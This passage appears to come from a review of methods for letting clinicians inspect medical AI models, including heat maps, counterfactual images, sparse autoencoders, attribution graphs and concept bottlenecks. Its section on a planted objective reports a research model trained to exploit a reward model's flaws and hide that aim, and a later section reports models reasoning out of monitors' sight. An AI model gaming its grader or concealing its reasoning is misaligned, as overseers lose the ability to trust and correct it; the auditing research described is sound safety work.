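Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps protect clinicians from a faulty model in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with a model's predictions. For three of those six, the researchers used models they had deliberately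 trained to be biased. One of these models gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, as Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps.

Without any model, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

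| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models did a lot of harm, and the heat maps did not significantly reduce it. The estimated reduction was 2.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the study can't rule out that the heat maps undid more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse.

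Some heat maps made the problem visible. Malcom and Smith mention that these maps highlighted areas of low bone density in patients over 80, although low bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia. But to recognise the problem, clinicians had to notice that the bright area was bone, remember that old people's bones are thinner, and work out that the model was treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. They had to do this while diagnosing the patient, and Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67 per cent of them did not know that models could be systematically biased.

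The fault also affected a whole group of patients, while each heat map covered only one. A program that plotted the model's predictions against age would probably have shown a jump at 80, and most of the clinicians could have said at once whether it made medical sense. In the swine fever study, a computer searched for the suspicious pairs of pigs and the vets only had to judge them, whereas clinicians using heat maps have to do the searching as well.

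The same team then tried hiding the model's wrong predictions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians chose treatments for similar patients. When the model was wrong about a disease, some clinicians saw its prediction and others saw a message that the model "defers to you". The results cover only the diseases for which the model would have withheld its prediction.

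| | No model | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped the clinicians from giving more unneeded treatments than they did without a model, but they still failed to give needed ones more often. They may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not. The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so a hospital's own system would probably do worse. Finding and repairing a fault before doctors use the model therefore looks much safer than filtering its predictions afterwards.

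Most research on heat maps has instead measured clinicians' trust. Of the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 33 explicitly measured whether explanations increased trust, and 24 of these found that they did. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations made clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86 per cent of deliberately wrong classifications. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to prevent overreliance, such as contrasting explanations.

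These numbers are small, and the median study had only ten clinicians, but they suggest that an explanation can easily make doctors comfortable without helping them catch mistakes. More trust may be good if a model is usually right, but it doesn't help a reviewer who wants to know when the model is wrong.

### Images altered until the answer changes

A heat map shows which parts of an image affected a network's output, but not which features of those parts did. If it highlights a patch of skin, the reason could be the skin's colour, its texture or a hair lying across it. A pink tint over the whole photograph would be even harder to show, because it has no particular location.

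In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used a different method on five programs, two of them smartphone apps, that judge whether a mole or other mark is melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. For each program, they trained a second network to redraw a photograph so that the program's answer changed. The new picture, called a counterfactual image, had to look realistic and stay close to the original, and the training discouraged changes that did not affect the answer. The researchers made two counterfactual images from each photograph, one that the program classified as benign and one as malignant.

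Two dermatologists independently compared these pairs without knowing how the program had classified each image. They first said which picture looked more like melanoma, then described in their own words every difference they noticed. Between them they covered thousands of images. The table gives some of the differences they found.

| What changed | Effect on the programs | Medical meaning |
|---|---|---|
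| Darker pigment in the mark | Nearly always towards melanoma | Recognised sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the mark | Usually towards melanoma | Recognised sign |
| Blue-white veil over the mark | Towards melanoma, mainly in one program | Recognised and fairly specific sign |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Depended on the program | May reflect sun exposure, but not in diagnostic guidelines |
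| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign in magnified images | At most a hint about where on the body the mark is |
| Pinker image | Depended on the program | Probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards melanoma | Could be skin tone or poor lighting |

The dermatologists recognised the first three as things they would look for themselves. The last two are more worrying. A program that reacts to a pink tint could give the same patient a different answer when the lighting changes. Darker surrounding skin had the strongest influence on a program whose training images showed only light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether that program was reacting to skin tone or to lighting, because the altered images mix the two. They consider both possibilities a problem, partly because cameras often reproduce dark skin less accurately.

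The researchers tested the effect of the pink tint directly by shifting the colour of 20,260 images by computer and running the programs again. Pinker images made a program called DeepDerm more likely to output "benign" and an app called Scanoma more likely to output "malignant", as the dermatologists' notes had implied. The other cues could not be confirmed this way because no software could reliably add, for example, a pattern of pigment without changing anything else.

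This method is much closer to the swine fever study than heat maps are. A computer produced pairs of cases that differed in something the program used, and specialists decided whether that difference should matter. Without the altered images, a dermatologist would have had to think of a pink tint before testing its effect, and few people would have thought of it.

The method also found that ModelDerm used a valid medical sign in reverse. On images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin, it treated darker pigment as a sign that a mark was benign. It had never been trained on such images and was the least accurate of the five programs on them. Ordinary testing would therefore have revealed a problem, and the altered images suggested what it was.

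Dermatologists can still report only what they can see and describe. A change too subtle to notice might strongly affect a program, and something rare in the photographs, such as a patch stuck to the skin, might not come up. Nobody had planted known faults in the five programs, so the share of their faults that the two dermatologists found is unknown.

An expert's approval of a program's cues is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because a program can use sensible cues and still weigh them badly. Scanoma agreed best with the dermatologists about which picture in a pair looked more malignant, but other programs were more accurate at telling melanoma from similar marks.

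Researchers have since produced altered images for other specialties. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging*, eye specialists could hardly tell the generated images from real ones. Realism helps specialists use their normal skills, but they may still miss changes that matter.

### Giving names to internal features

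Both of these methods work back from a network's answer. A reviewer could also try to interpret what happens inside the network, but a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, probably because networks represent more concepts than they have units.

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these concepts. It takes the list of numbers inside the original network at some stage and rewrites it as a sum:

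activity ≈ f₁ × pattern 1 + f₂ × pattern 2 + f₃ × pattern 3 + …

The patterns, which researchers call "features", are the same for every image, and each f is the strength of one pattern in a given image. Training adjusts the patterns so that the sum comes close to the original numbers while nearly all the strengths are zero. If only a few dozen features are active at once, each has a reasonable chance of representing something a person could name.

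Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, applied a sparse autoencoder to prostate cancer grading. Pathologists grade the disease by the shape and arrangement of its glands, which they sort into patterns numbered 3 to 5. The researchers started with a large network already trained on tissue images that describes each small square of tissue with 1,536 numbers. The autoencoder converted these numbers into 2,048 features, with 48 active in an average square. Another network then graded the cancer from the features alone.

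The names came from three pathologists, who had outlined structures such as cribriform (sieve-like) glands on each of 812 tissue samples. A program adjusted the features and selected those that best predicted how many of the three had marked a given spot. This gave names to 69 features, covering six kinds of structure, and left the other 1,979 unnamed.

These labels have better support than the kind Wentworth criticised, because the researchers tested them on biopsies from another hospital. On those biopsies, the features for cribriform glands scored 0.849 on the scale used for the pneumonia models, where guessing would score 0.5.

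Zafeiriou and colleagues also tested whether the grading network used the named features. They set the features for one pattern to zero and counted how many predictions of that pattern disappeared. Depending on the pattern and the test, between 49 and 98 per cent did, more than when they zeroed any of 20 random sets of unnamed features matched for number and activity. The named features clearly matter, but in the worst case about half of the predictions survived without them, so the network must have been able to reach those predictions through unnamed features. A pathologist who approved all 69 named features would therefore have reviewed only part of the basis for the grade.

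Even a full review would apply only to one version of the feature list, because retraining a sparse autoencoder from a different random start can produce different features. Zafeiriou and colleagues note this, citing earlier research. In their own repeated runs, however, the accuracy of the maps for five of the six structures stayed about the same.

In another study, *Histoscope*, two pathologists looked at panels of tissue images that activated the same feature. They judged that 82 per cent of the panels showed a single concept, including all 50 that the software had rated as showing one. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to label a network, but the study tested whether each feature had one meaning. An expert looking for faults also has to ask whether a diagnosis should depend on that feature. For example, a feature that responded only to a pathologist's pen marks would have one meaning,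 but a diagnosis should not depend on it.

Some researchers use features to remove a fault. Zafeiriou and colleagues describe EXPOSE, a system for predicting whether prostate cancer will return. It identifies features that track how an image was acquired and suppresses them before making a prediction. A statistical comparison can detect these features, since a feature that changes with the equipment is suspicious regardless of how it looks to a pathologist.

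Naming every feature by hand soon becomes impractical, so researchers often use another model to do it. *MedSAE* (2025) used a medical language model to describe features from a network for chest X-rays. The best-performing description, which identified the right images with an accuracy of 0.82, read "severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping" and also mentioned air under the skin. Those are three different findings, so a radiologist might ask which of them the feature detects, or whether it detects severe illness in general. The paper says that medical experts still need to check such results. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026), a language model also did the checking. This is fast, but if both models make the same error about what an X-ray shows, no one in the process could notice it.

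### Tracing one answer

A list of features is a little like the variables of a Bayesian network without the arrows. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to add the arrows for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more readable substitute for part of the model from 30 million features. For a single question, a program calculates which features were active and how much each one contributed to others and to the answer. It then removes the minor contributions, leaving an attribution graph. People read examples of text that activate each feature, write a label for it, and group features with similar labels.

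One question described a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to choose one other symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances. This was sensible because the patient may have preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that can affect eyesight.

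The graph included features that respond to preeclampsia, although the question did not contain the word. These features received their strongest input from the pregnancy, followed by the blood pressure, and they contributed to features for visual problems and for protein in the urine, another sign of the condition. Features for gallbladder and bile-duct disease were also active. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features in the real model, its most likely question changed to whether the patient had lost her appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

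A doctor can judge this graph much as they would judge a small Bayesian network. Pregnancy and high blood pressure should point to preeclampsia, and gallbladder disease is a reasonable alternative. The experiment also gives some evidence that the features' label is right, since removing the features had the effect a doctor would expect from that label.

In another, less reassuring example, a 45-year-old man had become tired and breathless over a month, and his ankles were swollen in the evenings. The model's suggested question was about chest pain. Features for heart failure received input from the swollen ankles and the breathlessness, as they should. But features for acute coronary syndrome, a sudden blockage of blood to the heart, also supported the question, and hardly any of the man's symptoms contributed to them. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was weighing the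 two diseases against each other. Because the question was a good one, a reviewer who saw only the model's output would have had no reason to look further.

An attribution graph covers far less than a Bayesian network's diagram. An arrow from pneumonia to breathlessness applies to every patient, so a doctor needs to check it only once. An attribution graph describes one answer to one question, and rewording the question might produce a different graph. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the questions they tried, and they say that even their successful examples capture a small fraction of what the model does. The substitute model also reproduces the original imperfectly, so they had to test their conclusions on the original.

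Reviewers also could not review all 30 million features in advance, because at one minute each, eight hours a day, this would take about 170 years. They have no rule like the one the pig experts supplied for picking out suspicious features in a language model, so they usually have to start from an answer that already interests them.

### Searching for a planted objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes a 2025 exercise at Anthropic that tested whether people could find a fault planted in a language model. The researchers trained the model to give whatever answers it predicted would score well with the program that rates answers during training, including answers that exploited the program's flaws. For instance, the model had learned that the program gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did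 not belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it.

Three of the four teams could examine the model's internal features and training data as well as ask it questions, and all three identified its hidden objective. The fourth team could only ask questions and did not identify it.

This comes close to an ideal test of whether seeing inside a model helps reviewers. But only one team had restricted access, and it might have failed for other reasons. The successful teams also had the training data, which included documents describing the flaws that the model had learned to exploit. A team that found those documents would have had much of the answer without examining any features. The result is better evidence for giving reviewers broad access than for using sparse autoencoders.

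The teams consisted of AI researchers, who were well placed to understand the fault. A similar exercise for a medical model would need a planted medical error, like the one the pneumonia model made about asthma, and reviewers who knew enough medicine to recognise it.

### Reading what a model writes

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A doctor can read this reasoning without special software or labeled features. If a model wrote that a patient's asthma made pneumonia less dangerous, a chest physician would see the mistake. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* argues that explanations in ordinary language can help doctors verify a diagnosis, but notes that the effect of different formats is unclear.

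But the text may not match what produced the answer. In the case of the man with swollen ankles, the model followed its question with a justification, which said in part that chest pain would raise the suspicion of a life-threatening heart condition. Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the graph whether this danger had influenced the question. Because the model wrote the justification afterwards, it is weaker evidence than reasoning that comes before an answer and that the model can use to reach it. A doctor who approved of the justification would have checked an argument for the question, but might not have checked why the model asked it.

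Reviewers may also have less to read in future. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other monitoring methods cannot yet fully replace it. A month earlier, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that the ability to solve problems without visible reasoning closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. If that continues, the models that can handle the hardest medical cases will also be able to leave the most out of what a doctor reads.

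## Combining hand-made structure with neural networks

Heat maps, named features and written reasoning are attempts to understand a neural network after it has been trained. A builder can also include a readable part in a system from the start, such as a list of medical findings, a Bayesian network or a rule that constrains the answers. An expert can then review that part much as Nathwani reviewed Pathfinder. This protects patients only if the system's answers come from the part the expert reviewed.

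### A network that reads and a diagram that reasons

In one design, a neural network turns an image or a text into named findings, and a hand-made Bayesian network works out what they imply. For instance, a neural network could read referral letters and output whether the patient is breathless, and the example network for pneumonia and heart failure could then compute the probability of pneumonia. That probability is 0.27 if the neural network outputs "yes" and about 0.01 if it outputs "no".

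A doctor can check the reported finding against the letter and review the diagram and its tables, but can't see how the neural network got from the words to the "yes". If the letter says that the patient's mother was breathless and the network attributes this to the patient, the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.27, although nothing in the diagram is wrong.

The builder can allow for such misreadings by adding a variable for the neural network's output, with an arrow from breathlessness to that variable. Suppose a test on old letters shows that the network marks breathlessness as present for 90 per cent of breathless patients and 5 per cent of the others. With those two numbers in the table, a positive output raises the probability of pneumonia only to 0.21. A doctor can check both numbers against a sample of letters.

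The new table still assumes that misreadings of different findings are unrelated. If a blurred X-ray makes the neural network report both a shadow and fluid on the lung, the graphical model counts one fault as two pieces of evidence. A reviewer might question the missing arrow between the two reports, but only after thinking about how the neural network fails.

Misread findings can matter more than the quality of the diagram, as they did when a non-expert entered the findings into Pathfinder. A neural network used to read the slides in place of the non-expert could make equally damaging mistakes.

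*NeRD* (2026) shows how much correct findings can improve diagnosis in a related system for skin lesions. The model writes statements about an image in standard medical terms and then produces a diagnosis, without a Bayesian network. The researchers took 73 cases in which the diagnosis and at least one statement were wrong, replaced the wrong statements with correct ones and ran the diagnosis again. This took 2.26 corrections per case on average and raised accuracy over the whole test from 80.76 to 85.82 per cent.

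That gain corresponds to about 20 of the 73 cases. In the other 50 or so, the diagnosis stayed wrong even though every statement was now right. Either the list of findings left out something important, or the step from findings to diagnosis was faulty. If a Bayesian network had performed that step, an expert could have checked its tables to find out which.

### Correcting a concept

A concept bottleneck is a neural network that has to predict named concepts first and then decide from those alone. For a breast ultrasound, the concepts might include whether a lump has a spiky margin and whether it is taller than it is wide, both of which suggest cancer. Experts label these concepts on the training images. In joint training, an algorithm then adjusts the whole network to reduce

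total error = λ × error on the concepts + error on the diagnosis.

If the builder sets λ to zero, the network can use the concept scores for anything that improves the diagnosis. A large λ keeps the scores close to the experts' labels but sometimes makes the diagnosis less accurate. Builders can also train the two parts separately, so that the part that predicts concepts gets no feedback about the diagnosis.

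Suppose the final part, with invented weights, computes

score = −2 + 3 × spiky margin + 1.5 × taller than wide

and turns the score into a probability of cancer with the same formula as in the pneumonia model. For one patient the network gives the spiky margin 0.1 and the shape 0.9, so the score is −0.35 and the probability 0.41. A radiologist who can see that the margin is spiky changes 0.1 to 1, and the probability rises to 0.91. A correction like this repairs one patient's answer. The network will make the same mistake on the next similar lump.

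Koh and colleagues introduced the name and the training schemes in 2020. In their experiments, a computer replaced wrong concept values with the correct ones, which usually made the models more accurate. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues write in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) that no people took part in that evaluation, so it could not show whether users would make the right corrections.

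Many later experiments have the same limitation. *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026) simulated a clinician who corrects every wrong concept in cancer images. These corrections raised the diagnosis score by 0.011 for masses, 0.034 for calcium deposits and 0.139 for lung nodules, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A real clinician would first have to notice which concepts were wrong, and correcting them would help very little for masses.

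Correcting only some of the mistakes can make the answer worse. Suppose the shape score of 0.9 was also wrong, because the lump is wider than it is tall. If the radiologist corrects both concepts, the predicted probability of cancer rises from 0.41 to 0.73. If the radiologist corrects only the shape, the probability falls to 0.15 even though the lump is malignant, because the two mistakes had partly cancelled each other out.

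Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, measured how often this happens, using photographs of 200 bird species with 50 concepts at a time. They corrected the concepts one by one in 512 random orders. Even for the models specially trained to do well once all 50 concepts were correct, 91.2 per cent of the orders included a point at which the model did worse on average than with no corrections. The harm was usually slight, and at the worst point it was typically equivalent to the probability of the right species falling from 0.80 to about 0.796.

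### When a score means more than its name

The breast example assumes that the score for "spiky margin" contains only information about the margin. In joint training, the network can learn to encode other information that helps the diagnosis in that score, which is called leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images. The right treatment depends partly on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the model's concepts, so the score for tumour grade (how aggressive the cells look) may also encode clues about spread.

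The following invented figures for 1,000 patients show how this can work.

| True grade | Has the cancer spread? | Patients | Score for "high grade" | Needs intensive treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | either | 400 | 0.95 | yes |
| low | yes | 120 | 0.40 | yes |
| low | no | 480 | 0.05 | no |

If a score above 0.5 counts as "high grade", the model gets every patient's grade right. Its final part recommends intensive treatment whenever the score is above 0.2, which is also right for every patient. A pathologist who checked the grades would find no mistakes, but could not explain why two patients with low-grade tumours received different recommendations. If the pathologist sees a score of 0.40 for a plainly low-grade tumour and changes it to 0, the correction is accurate, but the model no longer recommends intensive treatment for a patient whose cancer has spread.

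*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that classified people as male or not and encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as any accuracy above the best a model could achieve from the true concepts alone. In the example, true grade alone gives the right treatment for 880 of the 1,000 patients, so the surplus is 12 percentage points. The paper makes an exception for models with an openly declared extra channel, which can legitimately exceed the limit.

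Parisini and colleagues use information theory instead. Their main score is the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the predicted concept removes, minus the share that the true concept removes. In the example, the true grade removes 57 per cent of the uncertainty about treatment and the model's score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.43. A second score measures how much extra information the concepts carry about one another.

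Models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models on artificial data. Both got more than 99 per cent of the concepts and 99 per cent of the answers right. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model did as well as possible and the other fell 30 percentage points short. This test can also miss leakage. The biopsy model would pass it because, once the grade is corrected, the model does exactly as well as the best model that uses only the true grade.

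### Removing the leak or keeping it

The most direct remedy is to pass on only "yes" or "no" for each concept, a design that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a hard concept bottleneck. If the builder also trains the concept part separately, training does not encourage it to encode extra information in its answers. In the biopsy example, 0.40 and 0.05 both become "no", and the pathologist can trust that the recommendation depends on the grade. But 120 patients whose cancer has spread no longer get the treatment they need.

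This is why *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is benign, and often necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete. The paper is right that a readable model which ignores the spread of cancer is a bad one, but that doesn't mean the model should put that information under the name "high grade". A separate concept for spread, with its own evidence from a scan, would serve a doctor much better.

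Parisini and colleagues recommend checking whether a list of concepts is complete by training several simple and complex models on the true concepts before building the bottleneck. On a set of skin lesion images, the 18 available concepts were enough to separate benign from malignant lesions 99.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers removed a large share of the concepts, this fell to 84 per cent. Incomplete lists increased leakage in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they tried. A low λ and a final part too simple for the task also caused leakage.

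Espinosa Zarlenga had proposed two conditions under which leakage should be harmless. Roughly, the model must keep all the useful information in the image, and information about a named concept must stay in that concept's own score. Verghese and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, then proved that a model can come arbitrarily close to meeting these conditions while true corrections still do unlimited damage.

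As a further remedy, they proposed penalising the model during training whenever correcting one more concept makes its answer worse. In the bird experiment, this cut the share of orders of correction that included a harmful step from 91.2 to 51.4 per cent. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 78.21 to 78.11 per cent.

Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Harm Misleads*, question what such reductions mean. A model that ignored every correction would do no harm, and a model that starts from worse predictions has less room to get worse. They reproduced the bird experiment with 80 sets of concepts. In all 80, the penalty reduced harm, but the model also gave less probability to the right answers, almost entirely because its predictions were worse before any corrections.

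Lai and colleagues used breast ultrasound images to compare models trained for the average correction with models trained for the least favourable one. When both started from the same predictions, training for the least favourable correction reduced the harm caused by corrections, but in all 21 comparisons it reduced the benefit of helpful corrections even more. A hospital that chose the model that corrections harm least would therefore choose the one that makes worse use of its radiologists.

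### What people do with concepts they can change

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested concept bottlenecks on 705 members of the public. About half decided whether emails were fraudulent, and the rest told two species of sparrow apart. Each person judged ten items, and the model got eight of them right. The table shows how often people were right.

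| Help from the model | Emails | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and six concepts | 83% | 82% |
| The same, with concepts people could change | 83% | 83% |

The model's answer seems to have provided most of the benefit, since the differences between the last three rows could easily be due to chance. But the concepts did help people resist some of the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong about an email, people judged correctly 68 per cent of the time if they could see the concepts, compared with 55 per cent if they saw only the answer. There was no significant difference for birds.

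About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. The whole group changed only 22 per cent of the wrong concepts in the email task and 33 per cent in the bird task. Simulations that correct every wrong concept therefore correct far more than these people did. People were right on 88 per cent of the bird photographs where they changed at least one concept, and on 79 per cent of the others. The difference may partly reflect who chose to make changes, though Bogani and colleagues point out that people who made changes had no such advantage with emails.

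Furby and colleagues asked 12 doctors with expertise in skin disease to diagnose ten images each, using a concept bottleneck model that was right on about 70 per cent of them. The seven doctors who corrected the model's concepts were right 78.6 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent for the five who never did. The study was too small to rule out a substantial benefit or harm from correcting concepts, and it had no group of doctors working without the model.

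The doctors made 93 changes to the concepts, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. The changes mostly left the concepts at least as accurate as before, but the model's diagnoses did not improve to match. Furby and colleagues suggest that the model weighted the concepts differently than a doctor would. If so, the fault lay in the step from concepts to diagnosis, which the doctors could not edit.

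People also have little reason to check the concepts when the diagnosis looks right. *ReCAP* (2026) points out that a correct diagnosis can rest on wrongly predicted concepts. A doctor who agrees with the diagnosis may not correct those concepts, and the same errors could produce a wrong diagnosis for another patient.

### Drafts by language models

A language model can also help build a Bayesian network that then runs without it. The language model drafts the variables, arrows or probabilities, and experts correct the draft before the network is applied to a patient's findings. Experts can review every part of the network that produces the answer, but they can still miss a plausible error or something the draft left out.

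DisMech is a large project of this kind, though its diagrams have no probability tables. The Monarch Initiative, a consortium that builds open disease databases, uses language models to draft a record of how each disease works, including a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. In the diagram for Fabry disease, a faulty gene leads to a shortage of an enzyme, which causes a fatty substance to build up in cells, and separate branches lead from there to damage in the kidneys, heart and nerves. A reader can see from the branches that clearing the substance from the kidney's blood vessels does not prove that a drug protects the heart.

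The drafts appear much faster than people could write them. Mungall and Caufield (2026), in *A Disease Mechanisms Knowledge Base Built For and With Agentic AI*, reported about 500 disorders in February. By 29 July, the collection had 1,635 disorder files and 17,912 causal arrows, according to a draft paper by the Monarch Initiative. The doctors who built INTERNIST-1 needed two to four weeks for a single disease profile. But reviewing DisMech's arrows at one minute each, eight hours a day, would take one person 37 days, and a minute is not long enough to look up the evidence.

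Programs do part of the checking by confirming that each medical term exists in a standard vocabulary and that each quotation appears in the source the record cites. The draft paper acknowledges that a real quotation may not support the claim beside it, and that evidence is much more complete for the individual processes than for the arrows between them. Many records therefore have evidence that two processes occur in a disease, but not that one causes the other.

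The same gap would exist for probabilities. Suppose a language model drafted the breathlessness network and took the leak of 0.05 from a study of healthy young adults. A program that checked the figure against the study would accept it. But if the hospital's patients were mostly elderly and the correct leak was 0.15, the network would give a breathless patient a 0.27 probability of pneumonia instead of 0.17.

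Clinicians have to catch the errors that the programs cannot. Monarch Initiative's *Reviewing a DisMech Disease Report* tells them to read each report as they would grade the work of a bright but unsupervised junior colleague. They should look first for false or overstated claims, but omissions, such as listing six subtypes of a disease that has twelve, are "nearly as important". The instructions warn that the system writes fluently even when it is wrong, so clinicians should not treat "polished prose" as evidence.

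Reviewers only need to write "WRONG" and a few words of explanation. The project's staff then work out whether the system misread a source, used only part of it, relied on a bad one or invented something. They can do this because each claim has a recorded source. The INTERNIST-1 team traced its program's mistakes in a similar way. However, the clinicians read a written report from top to bottom, and a missing arrow may be hard to notice in text because a paragraph can read smoothly without it.

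Under the instructions, reviewers can become co-authors of an evaluation paper if one appears. The later draft paper describes a different test, of whether the diagrams improve reasoning about disease, and its results tables are still blank. In a note on that draft, the Monarch Initiative says a credible test would compare the same model or clinician with and without DisMech and have experts score the answers blind. That comparison would show whether the diagrams are useful, but to learn how many errors reviewers miss, the project would also have to plant errors for them to find.

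Before testing a draft against experts, the testers should have them draw their own diagrams without seeing it, because accepting a plausible arrow is easier than thinking of one. The testers should count false arrows and missing arrows separately, since two diagrams can agree on most pairs of variables just by leaving them unconnected. Patient records would be a better standard for the probabilities than experts' opinions, because the Leeds program did worse with clinicians' estimates.

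A language model that drafts thousands of diagrams may also repeat the same misunderstanding in hundreds of records, whereas different doctors tend to make different mistakes. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, 2025) warns of a similar problem with medical test questions, where a language model's systematic errors can distort both the evaluation and the later training of other models.

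### Rules that a network has to obey

An expert can also supply a rule that a neural network's answers must follow, without specifying the network's internal structure. The usual example is monotonicity, such as a rule that a higher fever never lowers the predicted risk of death. The patient's data go through an ordinary network, and the rule is the only part an expert can read.

A builder can enforce the rule by forbidding negative weights wherever the effect of temperature passes through the network. If the temperature rises, every unit that receives it gets a total at least as high as before. Neither replacing negative totals with zero nor multiplying by weights of zero or more can turn a rise into a fall, so the predicted risk can't fall. Inputs without a rule can still have negative weights where they enter the network.

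This guarantee limits what the network can learn. If all its units work this way, each further degree of fever must add at least as much to the risk score as the one before, so the score cannot level off. The builder can avoid this by including units whose output has an upper limit.

The harm is greater if the rule itself is wrong. If an expert insisted that confirming heart failure must never lower the probability of pneumonia, the small network for breathlessness could no longer lower that probability from 0.27 to 0.065 when a doctor confirms heart failure. It would lose the explaining away that made its answers correct.

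A correct rule can make a network look less accurate on past patients, just as a repair to the asthma curve can. In the pneumonia example, 5 per cent of asthmatic patients died with intensive care and 11 per cent of other patients died. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma and the network has no other input. If the rule forbids the network from predicting a lower risk for patients with asthma, the network fits the records best by predicting a 10.4 per cent risk of death for everyone. This is safer than predicting 5 per cent for asthmatic patients when a hospital is deciding whom to send home, but it is still only about half the 20 per cent death rate they would have at home.

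The network might also make the same error through wheezing despite the rule, just as part of the error could remain after the asthma curve is deleted. If a network receives only pixels, nobody can state a rule about spiky margins unless the network also has a concept for the margin.

A builder can penalise violations of a rule during training instead of forbidding them. Verghese and colleagues used such a penalty, although their rule concerned corrections to concepts, not signs of disease. About half of the correction orders still broke the rule afterwards, so a penalty does not guarantee compliance.

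A computer can check a finished network whichever method the builder used. For yes-or-no signs, it can compare pairs of cases as in the swine fever study. Twenty signs give about ten million pairs, which is manageable because a neural network computes each answer quickly. For measurements such as temperature, a program can divide the possible inputs into regions in which each unit is either on or off. Within a region the risk score is a simple weighted sum, so it rises with an input whose weight is positive and falls with one whose weight is negative. In the breathlessness network, the program would report that confirming heart failure lowers the answer whenever the first unit is on, and a doctor would then have to confirm that this is correct. Large networks have far too many regions to examine one by one.

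### Whether the readable part determines the answer

These designs look similar on a screen because each shows an expert something in medical language, but they differ in how much of the answer depends on what the expert sees.

| Design | What an expert can read | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network feeding a Bayesian network | The findings, the diagram and its tables | Determines it, once the network has reported the findings |
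| Concept bottleneck that passes on only "yes" or "no" | The concepts | Determines it, through weights that the expert may not see |
| Concept bottleneck that passes on scores or has an extra channel | The concepts | Determines part of it, and sometimes very little |
| Bayesian network drafted by a language model | Everything | Determines it |
| Neural network with a rule | The rule | Excludes some answers without choosing among the rest |

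The third row covers some popular designs, including concept embedding models, which replace each concept's single score with a list of numbers. This makes them more accurate but allows more leakage. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing up to 90 per cent of the concepts from such a model for bird species left its accuracy essentially unchanged. An expert who had carefully reviewed all the concepts would have learned little about how the model recognised birds.

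A low leakage score does not rule this out. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a near-zero score for one design, but only because that design predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts carry no extra information.

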